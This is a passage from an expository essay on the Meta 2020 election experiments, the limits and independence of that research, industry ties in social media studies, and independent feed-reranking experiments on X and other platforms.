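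The team chose a correction that controls the false discovery rate, the share of announced findings that one should expect to be false. In its basic form, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. (If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller result, the smaller result replaces the earlier one.) The Trump estimate had the third-smallest p-value, after the two effects on political participation, which gives

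0.015 × 16 ÷ 3 = 0.08.

The team used a slightly refined version of this method and got an adjusted figure, called a q-value, of 0.076. The team had said in advance that it would count a result as significant only if its q-value was below 0.05, so the Trump effect narrowly missed the threshold. The polarisation estimate, with a p-value of 0.049 and a q-value of 0.189, missed it by much more.

The advertising study gives a good reason to use such a correction. When Meta removed only the targeted ads, the Trump vote appeared to rise by 0.027, with a p-value of 0.0069, less than half that of the deactivation result. But when Meta removed all political ads, including the targeted ones, the researchers found no such effect. The apparent change also came mainly from people who would have seen relatively few political ads. It looks like a fluke. The study tested nine outcomes for each of three treatments,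 so one or two flukes are to be expected. After the correction, the result had a q-value of 0.158.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that research involving Meta has held benefits and harms to different standards. In one study of well-being, the company's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence of a benefit. In work on voter turnout, the company's researchers used the ordinary 0.05 threshold without a correction. Under either rule, the Trump result would have counted as an effect of Facebook on how people vote.

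This does not show that the 2020 team chose its threshold to protect Meta. The team registered the rule before it had the outcome data, and applied it to flattering and unflattering results alike. A study with one main outcome also needs a correction less than a study with 16 does. The complaint is stronger against the company's research as a whole. If studies that look for benefits use lenient tests and studies that look for harms use strict ones, a reader who counts the significant findings will get too favourable a picture. The correction prevents false alarms but also causes studies to miss more real effects, and a regulator worried about elections might reasonably want to hear about an effect that just fails a strict test.

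In the deactivation experiment, about 20% of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would, so some votes were open to change. The estimated effect on votes also stays below zero under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out. But participants' opinion of Trump barely moved. From the usual relationship between opinion and vote, Allcott and colleagues would have expected votes to change by about 0.008, less than a third of their estimate. The true effect is most likely smaller than 0.026 and may be zero. It would be equally misleading to report that Facebook won votes for Trump or that it had no effect on votes.

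### A few weeks against years of use

When the first papers came out, Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the treatments may have been too short, or that the platforms may already have been around for too long. People also have other sources of information, and only about 7% of what the typical US Facebook user sees in the feed is about politics, so even a large change to the feed may be a small change to all the political news someone sees.

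The length of the treatments matters because attitudes may form and fade slowly. Suppose ten years of Facebook have made users 0.5 SD more polarised on average, and a tenth of this effect fades each year after they leave. After five weeks away, their polarisation will have fallen by about 0.005 SD. The width of the published interval implies that the deactivation experiment could reliably detect an effect on affective polarisation only if it was at least about 0.044 SD, nine times as large as this fall. The experiment would therefore almost certainly have given a null result, even though we assumed that Facebook had polarised users substantially.

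Suppose instead that the effect mostly fades within a month unless exposure continues. Then five weeks away would have removed most of the 0.5 SD, and the researchers could not have missed a change that large. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect that depends on daily exposure, but it provides little evidence about one that builds up over years. Allcott and colleagues similarly conclude that any effect of Facebook on polarisation is either small or accumulates over more than five weeks.

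The experiment reduced like-minded posts, so its null result also cannot show what would happen if Facebook increased them. Removing these posts might calm people less than adding them would inflame them.

### Experienced users

Nearly everyone in these experiments already knew the platforms well. They may respond to a change differently from someone who has just joined, even if both receive the same treatment for the same length of time.

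One reason a null result can miss a real effect is saturation. In the like-minded experiment, people in the treatment group still saw about 92 posts a day from their own side. If the first 20 have all the effect, removing 51 of the original 143 will produce a null result, even though going from none to 20 would have changed people's views. The experiment measured the effect of seeing somewhat less like-minded content among people who still saw a lot of it.

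Another reason is that people make lasting choices early on. New users add friends, follow pages and join groups, often from the platform's suggestions. Participants in the feed experiments kept the connections they had built over years, so their new feeds still drew on those early choices. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, which reports on a later experiment, notes that the Meta studies could not show whether early exposure to the algorithm had already shaped people's views.

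The like-minded experiment offers some evidence against this worry, because its effects did not differ noticeably by how long people had been on Facebook. But this comparison was exploratory, everyone in it had joined before the study began, and smaller groups give less precise estimates. A real test would need people who had never used the platform, who were hard to find in the United States in 2020.

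### Changing one feed at a time

The treatment and control groups live in the same society, so comparing them can't reveal effects that the platform has on both equally. Suppose Facebook rewards politicians for insulting their opponents, and they start doing the same on television. People who leave Facebook hear the same insults on the evening news as people who stay. The experiment will not detect this effect, however much it has worsened political debate.

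The problem also arises within the feed. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose feeds the algorithm had ranked. If the algorithm led those friends to write angrier posts, it also affected the participant. In Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, most of the extra votes came through users' friends, so such interference can be large.

Allcott and colleagues say their experiment cannot capture how people and news outlets would adjust if all Americans left Facebook at once, so its results do not show what the country would be like without Facebook. People might start reading better newspapers, or they might move to a platform that polarises them more. News outlets that depend on Facebook for readers would also change what they cover.

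Cunningham, an economist who worked at both Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate how much these limits matter in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* The three feed experiments changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, while Cunningham estimates that it has grown by 1.1 SD nationwide over 40 years. The experiments reduced political content by about 15%, for a matter of weeks and for one user at a time, after Facebook had already cut back partisan posts. Allowing roughly for all this, Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than the effects such experiments would measure.

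Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or about a quarter to a half of the national growth. Cunningham argues that the results are consistent even with social media having caused all of it. But the multiplier is a rough personal judgement and 0.03 SD is an upper limit, so the true total could also be close to zero. The null results are compatible with this whole range, and we can't use the calculation to narrow it.

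Cunningham concludes from other evidence that social media probably does not account for most of the rise in US polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio still spread a lot of partisan argument, and other countries have not become more polarised in the same way.

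## How independent was the 2020 study?

The null results would be much weaker evidence if Meta had steered the study towards them. Nobody has produced evidence that the company altered a finding, and the people best placed to notice say it did not. Critics have questioned the limits Meta set on the research, its changes to the feed during the experiments, and its public account of the results. Some also doubt that the results still apply.

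### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, published his assessment in *Science* alongside the first papers. He called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for later collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". They could report whatever they found, but Meta had to approve the questions they studied and agree to prepare the data.

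In the interview with Hendrix, Wagner said one condition for independent research is that a study should not depend wholly on the company for its funding. The 2020 study depended wholly on Meta, which provided $20 million, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

Researchers should also have the raw data. Academics often get it by becoming temporary employees of a social media company. The 2020 team had decided to take no money from Meta, so unlike in most of their work, they never had individual users' raw data on their own computers.

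Meta also limited what the academics could test. Some wanted to try new changes to the feed, which Facebook could have adopted if they reduced polarisation or false beliefs, but Meta refused. The team instead tested removing or rearranging things Facebook already had, so its results can't show whether a better design would have done more.

The academics sometimes had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined to provide it. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data. When an academic replied that Meta had refused to provide it, the researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell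 whether Meta's staff had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He found that Meta's researchers were more forthcoming about methods and readily offered advice on them.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, which they told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. The first headlines then suggested that Facebook had done little harm. The order also has an innocent explanation, since the experiments were quicker to analyse and editors at leading journals prefer causal results. The academics agreed to it, but they could have started with a broad description of the political information on Facebook, which Wagner says would have taken much longer.

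In the project's defence, several of the academics and Wagner himself told CJR that Meta had supplied virtually all the data the academics requested and had not tried to influence the research. Some of the academics were longtime critics of Facebook, but Meta already knew many of the team through Social Science One, and Wagner concedes that one could call them "pre-vetted".

Wagner objects to an arrangement in which good research depends on Meta's continued goodwill, and his objection holds even if Meta behaved well. Later events support him. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) cites a report that Meta had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024. The academics could not repeat their experiments without Meta's cooperation.

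### Emergency changes to the feed

Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, designed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

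The changes matter because the algorithmic feed was the control condition. Similarly, if a hospital improved its usual care halfway through a trial comparing that care with a new drug, the trial could still show how the drug compared with the care patients received. But the drug might look worse than it would have against the hospital's normal care.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem using a separate Meta dataset on how often Facebook users viewed links to news sites. They found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the months before and after.

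Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and about 4.4% of the chronological feed. The algorithmic figure is 40.9% lower. (Measured from the other side, the chronological figure is 69% higher, as in the table in the previous section.) Now suppose that the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them it would have been

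2.6% ÷ 0.76 = 3.4%,

which is only about 22% lower than the chronological feed.

This probably overstates the problem, because the experiment began on 24 September and the drop began on 3 November. If the changes affected only the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days, the normal figure would be about 3.0%, or 32% lower than the chronological feed's. On these rough assumptions, the emergency changes account for between a fifth and a half of the reported gap.

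The true share could fall outside that range. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues compared different periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other events after the election may have contributed to the drop. A surge in false election claims may also have hidden part of the changes' effect. And if the changes discouraged participants' friends from sharing dubious links, the chronological feed would also have contained slightly fewer of them.

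Guess and colleagues' random assignment is still sound, because both groups were studied over the same weeks and differed only in their feeds. This supports the 40.9% as a comparison with the algorithm Facebook ran that autumn, but gives less support to the paper's broader suggestion that algorithms may not be the root cause of polarisation. The researchers caution that the results might have been different if they had tested another ranking system as the alternative to Facebook's own. But this caution concerns the treatment group's feed, and readers wouldn't learn from it that the control group's feed had changed during the study.

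The algorithmic feed would probably have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one in normal times too, because a difference remains even if the emergency changes caused the whole 24%. The size of the difference in normal times is uncertain.

The null result on attitudes also holds for that autumn, but it's harder to extend to Facebook's usual algorithm. A chronological feed might calm people in some ways but also anger them by showing them more untrustworthy posts. If so, Meta would have exaggerated the second effect by making the algorithmic feed unusually free of such posts, and might have hidden a fall in polarisation. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the experiment can't rule it out.

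The reshare and like-minded experiments also ran for three months around the election, so the changes could have affected their control groups too. The deactivation and advertising experiments should be less affected, because their comparisons ended by election day. Outsiders can't check this fully, since Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

Preregistration could not solve this problem because it bound only the researchers to a plan, and Meta could still change its feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm because it knows that researchers are studying it. They don't accuse Meta of this, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud after an election. But they also cite Facebook employees who claim that Meta later dropped the safeguards for growth. If so, the experiment tested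 a better feed than the one users had afterwards.

### How Meta described the results

When the first papers came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made two claims about the growing body of research they belonged to. He wrote that it offered little sign that the main features of the company's products "alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". He also wrote that it offered little sign of these features meaningfully changing people's political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour.

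The word "alone" makes the first claim easy to defend. Hendrix and Barrett call it a straw man, because serious critics say that social media makes polarisation worse, not that it is the only cause. Wagner agrees that nobody was arguing that social media was the only cause when the study began.

The data don't fully support the second claim. Null results from three months of changed feeds can't rule out every meaningful effect on attitudes, and one of the changes did affect beliefs. Participants who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news, as Clegg acknowledges in his own post.

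Wagner, *Science* and some of the academics objected to Clegg's account. According to Wagner, Meta wanted to release the statement before the papers, but Stroud and Tucker "vociferously objected" and the company waited. The academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet with Meta's team.

In the post, Clegg also said that questions about social media's effects were not fully settled and that these papers wouldn't end the debate. Meta had some reason to complain about how *Science* presented the work. The journal headlined its package of papers "Wired to Split", although none of the feed experiments in it had found that Facebook's design made people more polarised. Meta asked the journal to add a question mark, according to CJR. *Science* replied that its presentation was fair.

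The headline fits better with another paper in the package, which found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw very different political news. Its researchers said the feed's algorithm increased this separation. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter published in *Science* two months later, argued that the evidence did not support this claim for partisan separation overall. The project's papers could therefore overstate Facebook's influence as well as understate it.

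The argument resumed when the deactivation paper came out in 2024. Meta said the findings showed "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Matthew Gentzkow, one of the paper's lead authors, told NBC News that the study could not show whether social media was causing polarisation "in a decade-long sense". Participants who left Facebook became less active in politics online and less informed about recent news, so Meta's summary was wrong about behaviour and beliefs even in the short run.

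Hendrix and Barrett think that Meta's leaked internal documents are more compelling than the experiments. Some describe measures that staff believed would reduce polarisation or incitement but that executives declined to adopt. The documents are strong evidence about how the company made decisions, but they don't show how much Facebook changed its users' attitudes. The experiments measured this, though only over periods of up to three months.

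### Findings about a platform that has changed

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, agrees with Wagner that the studies were rigorous and even calls them beautiful. But in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he argues that knowledge from one-off field experiments online "decays too rapidly because the object of study changes too rapidly". A drug trial from 2020 is still useful because human bodies, unlike social media platforms, haven't changed much since.

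His main example is Instagram, which moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 under pressure from TikTok. The version of Instagram tested in the chronological-feed paper no longer existed when the paper appeared in 2023.

Facebook has also changed, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that three of the company's interventions changed which political content could reach users. Its evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured posts from the pages people followed, not what appeared in people's feeds.

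Scientists normally find out whether a result holds elsewhere by repeating the study. Munger thinks that is impossible here because Meta will not agree to it and the platforms of 2020 are gone. He mocks the papers' caveats, including the one about other ranking systems, which he paraphrases as "our results might have been different if we had run a different experiment". He particularly dislikes Allcott and colleagues' hope, in the deactivation paper, that their study can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy, and he asks what people were saying before the study that they can't say now.

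Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked many of the company's documents, had endorsed the chronological feed as a reform, and according to CJR the idea also seemed to appeal to some members of Congress. After the experiment, supporters of the reform could no longer assume that it would quickly reduce polarisation. They also had reason to worry that it would show people more untrustworthy posts, although the emergency changes make the size of that risk uncertain.

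How quickly a finding goes out of date also depends on what it is about. The share of untrustworthy posts in a feed can change with the next update. The finding that people's political attitudes barely moved under five quite different treatments is partly about people, who change more slowly than software, but applying it to another platform or decade is still a leap.

Drew Dimmery, a co-author of several of the 2020 papers, accepts much of this. In *Enough?*, Dimmery and Munger (2025) respond to statisticians who had argued that randomised trials are "enough". They agree that experiments are better than observational studies, but argue that researchers also need to know a great deal about how times and places differ, which they cannot learn from random assignment.

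Munger (2024), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, concludes that governments should regulate platforms proactively, because even the platforms don't understand their own effects. The argument that evidence about a platform goes out of date only partly supports this conclusion, because it also applies to the evidence for a rule about how the platform's feed should work. A government that had required chronological feeds in 2020 might have increased the share of untrustworthy posts.

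### Industry ties across the field

Readers of the 2020 papers can at least see that Meta was involved, whereas much other research on social media doesn't disclose its authors' ties to the industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 49% of the 295 articles they checked, but only 20% of the articles disclosed one in the authors' affiliations, competing interests statement or acknowledgements. The Berkman Klein Center's headline, *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), refers to this 29-point difference. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

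An article counted as tied if a job, funding or a collaboration linked at least one author to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The tie had to fall within the period for which the journal asks authors to declare interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. It did not have to concern the article's subject. For example, a grant from Google would count for an author writing about Twitter, because researchers should also disclose ties to a competitor.

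Under this rule, a few researchers with ties can affect many articles. Only 21% of the individual authors had one. If a paper has four authors and each has a 21% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one of them has a tie is

1 − 0.79⁴ = 0.61.

Half of the articles can therefore have ties even though most authors have none.

Collaboration was the most common kind of tie. All the academics in the 2020 study gained this tie by writing papers with Meta's staff, though they took no money from the company. They appear in the count the same way as someone with a large grant from Meta.

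The method also misses many ties, such as consulting work, shares and unrestricted gifts. The researchers compared public records with journal editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The 49% therefore includes some weak ties but leaves out some strong ones.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. They found an author or editor with a tie for 194 of the 295 articles, or 66%. Journals usually keep reviewers anonymous, so for the other 101 articles the researchers had to estimate how often a reviewer had a tie.

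They based this estimate on 82 reviewers of 49 articles who had agreed to let the journals publish their names. About 30% of these reviewers had recent ties. If every article had two reviewers and each had a 30% chance of a tie, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.70² = 0.51.

That would add about 52 of the remaining 101 articles and bring the total to 83%. The researchers themselves calculated 79.9%, with a range from 74% to 85%.

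Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. If only 10% of the anonymous reviewers had ties, the same calculation would give about 72%, and if none did, it would give 66%. Assumptions about the 82 reviewers can move the estimate between about two thirds and four fifths, but most of the articles had some tie in either case.

A tie isn't proof of bias, and the study did not test whether authors with ties reported results more favourable to the companies. It did find that articles with ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common than expected in research on how platforms work. Companies may be directing attention towards users and away from their products, or they may be funding people who already study users. The researchers say they can't tell which. They also don't know whether ties help scientists become prominent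 or whether companies seek out scientists who already are.

Other industries give some reason for concern. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that studies funded by drug companies routinely report larger treatment benefits than other studies do. They also explain how this bias can arise without dishonesty. If some legitimate methods tend to find less harm than others, and a company funds only the researchers who use them, those researchers will publish more and advance faster, even though nobody has told them what to find.

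The critics disclose some ties of their own. Jevin West, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, was a senior member of a project that Meta funded in 2018, although he received none of the money. His university centre has had support from Microsoft. The team has kept its dataset private because it could not anonymise the researchers in it, so outsiders can't easily check how the team classified each article.

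### Research that Meta did not publish

A company can also influence what the public knows by keeping its own results private. In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other companies described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury in a court filing. Horwitz (2025) reports the filing's contents in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

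According to the filing, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using the company's platforms. Those who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Staff privately assured Clegg that the findings were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

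Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by Legal Reader, Stone described it as a pilot that was meant to "overcome expectation effects" but failed to. An expectation effect occurs when people report a change because they expect one. Someone who has often read that Facebook makes people unhappy may report feeling better after leaving it, even if leaving made no difference. Drug trials address this by giving the control group a placebo, but people in a Facebook study know whether they have stopped using it.

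The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to other deactivation experiments, including the one whose political results Meta welcomed in 2024. It may matter less there, since people probably have weaker expectations about how leaving Facebook will affect their politics than their mood. The pilot could also have been published with an explanation of what was wrong with it.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute yet. When Horwitz reported on the filing, the documents it quotes were not public, and Meta opposed their release. According to Firstpost, Stone has stressed that the story relies on context the plaintiffs chose. Without the documents, other researchers can't see how many people took part or how Meta concluded that the pilot had failed.

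If the allegation is true, it damages the wider body of research more than the 2020 election study. Meta's researchers have published papers suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each of these findings may be true. But suppose a company runs ten sound studies, five of which find benefits and five harms, and publishes only the five that found benefits. Each published paper would be accurate, but anyone who read them all would conclude that the product does no harm.

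Meta could not withhold papers in this way under the terms of the 2020 study. The outside academics ran their own deactivation experiments in the same year as Project Mercury, and these also measured how people felt. The team released the results as a working paper in April 2025, according to CSMaP's *2020 Election*, a page from the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs.

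## What have social media experiments found without the platform's permission?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on social media without the platforms' approval. They can't change what a platform's servers send, so they alter feeds after they reach users' computers or pay users to change their settings. In *Platform-independent experiments on social media* (2025), Joshua Tucker, one of the two academics who led the 2020 election study, and Jennifer Allen note that platforms rarely agree to collaborate. They see the new experiments as a middle ground between laboratory studies and platform partnerships that are hard to repeat.

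### Reordering feeds in the browser

A browser extension, such as an ad blocker, is a small program that can read and alter web pages with the user's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to reorder feeds on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party.

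*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. When a participant opened X's algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. Software there picked out the political posts, and a large language model checked each one for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. The server then sent back the reordered feed. The process delayed the first posts by about three seconds, including for the control groups.

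The team ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% less of this material than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers did not have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added ones from other participants' feeds.

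The 1,256 people who completed the study used X unaltered for three days, then spent seven days in a treatment or control group. The next day they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to at least three years of the long-term growth in US affective polarisation.

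Both intervals come close to zero. The standard error in the first experiment was about 1 degree, so its minimum detectable effect was about 2.8 degrees, more than the effect it found. A study this size gets a significant result mainly when chance pushes the estimate up, so the true effect may well be smaller than 2.1 degrees. But the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both results being at least this strong in the predicted directions would be about

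0.0175 × 0.018 = 0.0003,

or roughly 1 in 3,000. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% had noticed no change in their experience of X. How long the effect lasts is unknown. Short surveys inside the feed showed changes in anger and sadness too, but these were no longer detectable the day after the experiment.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the method on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new rankings, three of which they had chosen through a competition among researchers. One ranking moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added posts from reliable news outlets. Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The rankings had no detectable effect on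 knowledge of the news, even when the extension added news to the feed. The experiment ran for six months, but participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months when they answered the last survey.

### Paying people to change a setting

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and return for a final survey. In all, 4,965 people did so.

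Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction. For each, they compared users who switched with similar users assigned to keep their original feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
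| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 (not significant) |
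| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 (not significant) |

Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's views more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching it off had no detectable effect on these views.

A significant result next to a null one doesn't prove that the two effects differ, because the null result might just be imprecise. Here the null result is precise enough to rule out a full reversal. If switching off had fully undone the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.124 SD, but the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD.

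This is probably because the algorithm influences whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material.

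The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the two groups of users. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone first joins X.

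The asymmetry matters for the 2020 study because all of its treatments took something away. Participants kept the connections they had built over years, and the X experiment suggests that such connections can preserve an algorithm's influence after it is removed. A null result from removing an algorithm may therefore correctly predict the effect of dropping it now, but be weak evidence of the effects it has already had.

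The X experiment gives less reason to doubt the 2020 null results on polarisation. Switching the algorithm on didn't change affective polarisation or partisanship either, and these estimates were precise. It did change opinions on policies and current events, which may shift more easily over a few weeks than feelings about the parties.

### What independence cost

Unlike a platform, Gauthier and colleagues could not see which feed most participants had open, so they had to ask. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this only for the few hundred who ran an optional extension, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. The researchers also say their sample was too small to reliably compare effects across different kinds of users.

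The extension experiments left out phones, where most social media use happens. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a desktop browser, and Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If participants also scrolled on their phones, they saw the ordinary feed there, which would make the measured effects smaller. Paying people to change a setting avoids this problem, because they don't need to install anything.

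Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment and screened over 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the results describe unusually persistent volunteers. The 2020 study had a similar weakness. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

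Browser extensions depend on code that the platform can rewrite at any time. In their practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues advise researchers to monitor extensions for breakdowns, although in their experience the relevant code stays stable for long periods. They also warn that a platform's algorithm may respond to the experiment. If people stop clicking on hostile posts because an extension has hidden them, the platform may start sending fewer, which makes it harder to tell whether the extension or the algorithm caused the effect.

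A platform can also change its algorithm during an independent experiment, as Meta did in 2020, but an extension lets researchers see what appeared in both groups' feeds. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, whereas outsiders had to estimate the effect of Meta's emergency changes from a separate dataset. Independent teams can also share their data and code more freely. Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues posted theirs for anyone to download, while researchers who want the 2020 data must apply and work inside a secure system.

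Experiments done without the platform can still have ties to the industry. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund the experiment by Stray and colleagues, and two Jigsaw employees are co-authors. Google doesn't own any of the three platforms, but Jigsaw's involvement would count as a tie under the rule Bak-Coleman and colleagues used in their survey of the field.

### The New York University case

Independent researchers also risk legal threats. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied political advertising using a browser extension called Ad Observer, which about 6,500 volunteers installed, according to CPO Magazine. It copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and information about why Facebook had shown them those ads. The project collected this data without altering anyone's feed.

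Two weeks before the 2020 election, while the partnered experiments were running, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter. The company demanded that they stop using the tool and take down their earlier results, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supported them. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads platform* quotes the company's ban on collecting data "using automated means (without our prior permission)".

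In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook shuts down NYU academics' research on ads, citing 'data scraping'* (2021). Other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project also lost their access.

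Facebook defended the shutdown on privacy grounds. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the extension collected usernames and links to profiles and that its makers had designed it to evade detection. Clark said Facebook had spent months trying to offer the researchers another form of access, and linked the shutdown to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days after the shutdown, the FTC told Facebook that the order didn't require it.

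The privacy concern was reasonable in principle, because volunteers can't consent for other people whose details appear on their screens. But Facebook was enforcing its own rules against people investigating it. An extension that reorders a feed must also read it automatically, so a platform could object to it on the same grounds. Asking people to change a setting is safer, since any user is free to do so.

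### Do independent experiments find larger effects?

In the most similar studies, switching off the algorithm had no significant effect on polarisation, either on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 or on X in 2023. The evidence therefore doesn't show that experiments find effects once the company isn't involved.

Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD, which they describe as significant because its p-value was below 0.05. The 2020 team's estimate for leaving Facebook was slightly larger, at 0.031 SD, but they didn't count it as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, so their effect might not have been significant under the 2020 team's rule.

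The results from Piccardi and colleagues differ more from those of the 2020 experiments, for several possible reasons. They moved only hostile posts, whereas Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. Partly because of how they chose their sample, about 32% of the posts participants viewed were about politics or social issues, compared with about 7% of a typical US Facebook feed in 2020. They also studied a different platform in a different election, and asked about feelings towards the other party the day after treatment. To isolate the effect of Meta's involvement, researchers would have to run the same treatment on the same platform at the same time, with and without the company.

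Independence let both extension teams test new feed designs, which Meta had refused to allow in the 2020 study.

### Which methods would work for AI assistants?

People can use AI assistants in a browser, so an extension could intercept their replies as it does social media posts. Reordering would be of little use because an assistant usually writes one reply instead of choosing from a stock of posts, so the extension would have to change the words, for example by removing flattery or adding a missing counterargument. Tools that change the content of posts already exist for social media. The extension in *Social-Annotate* (2026) can send a post to an outside server, where a language model could rewrite it, and display the new version. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension that replaces content on Reddit pages and keeps participants' comments on the new content from reaching Reddit.

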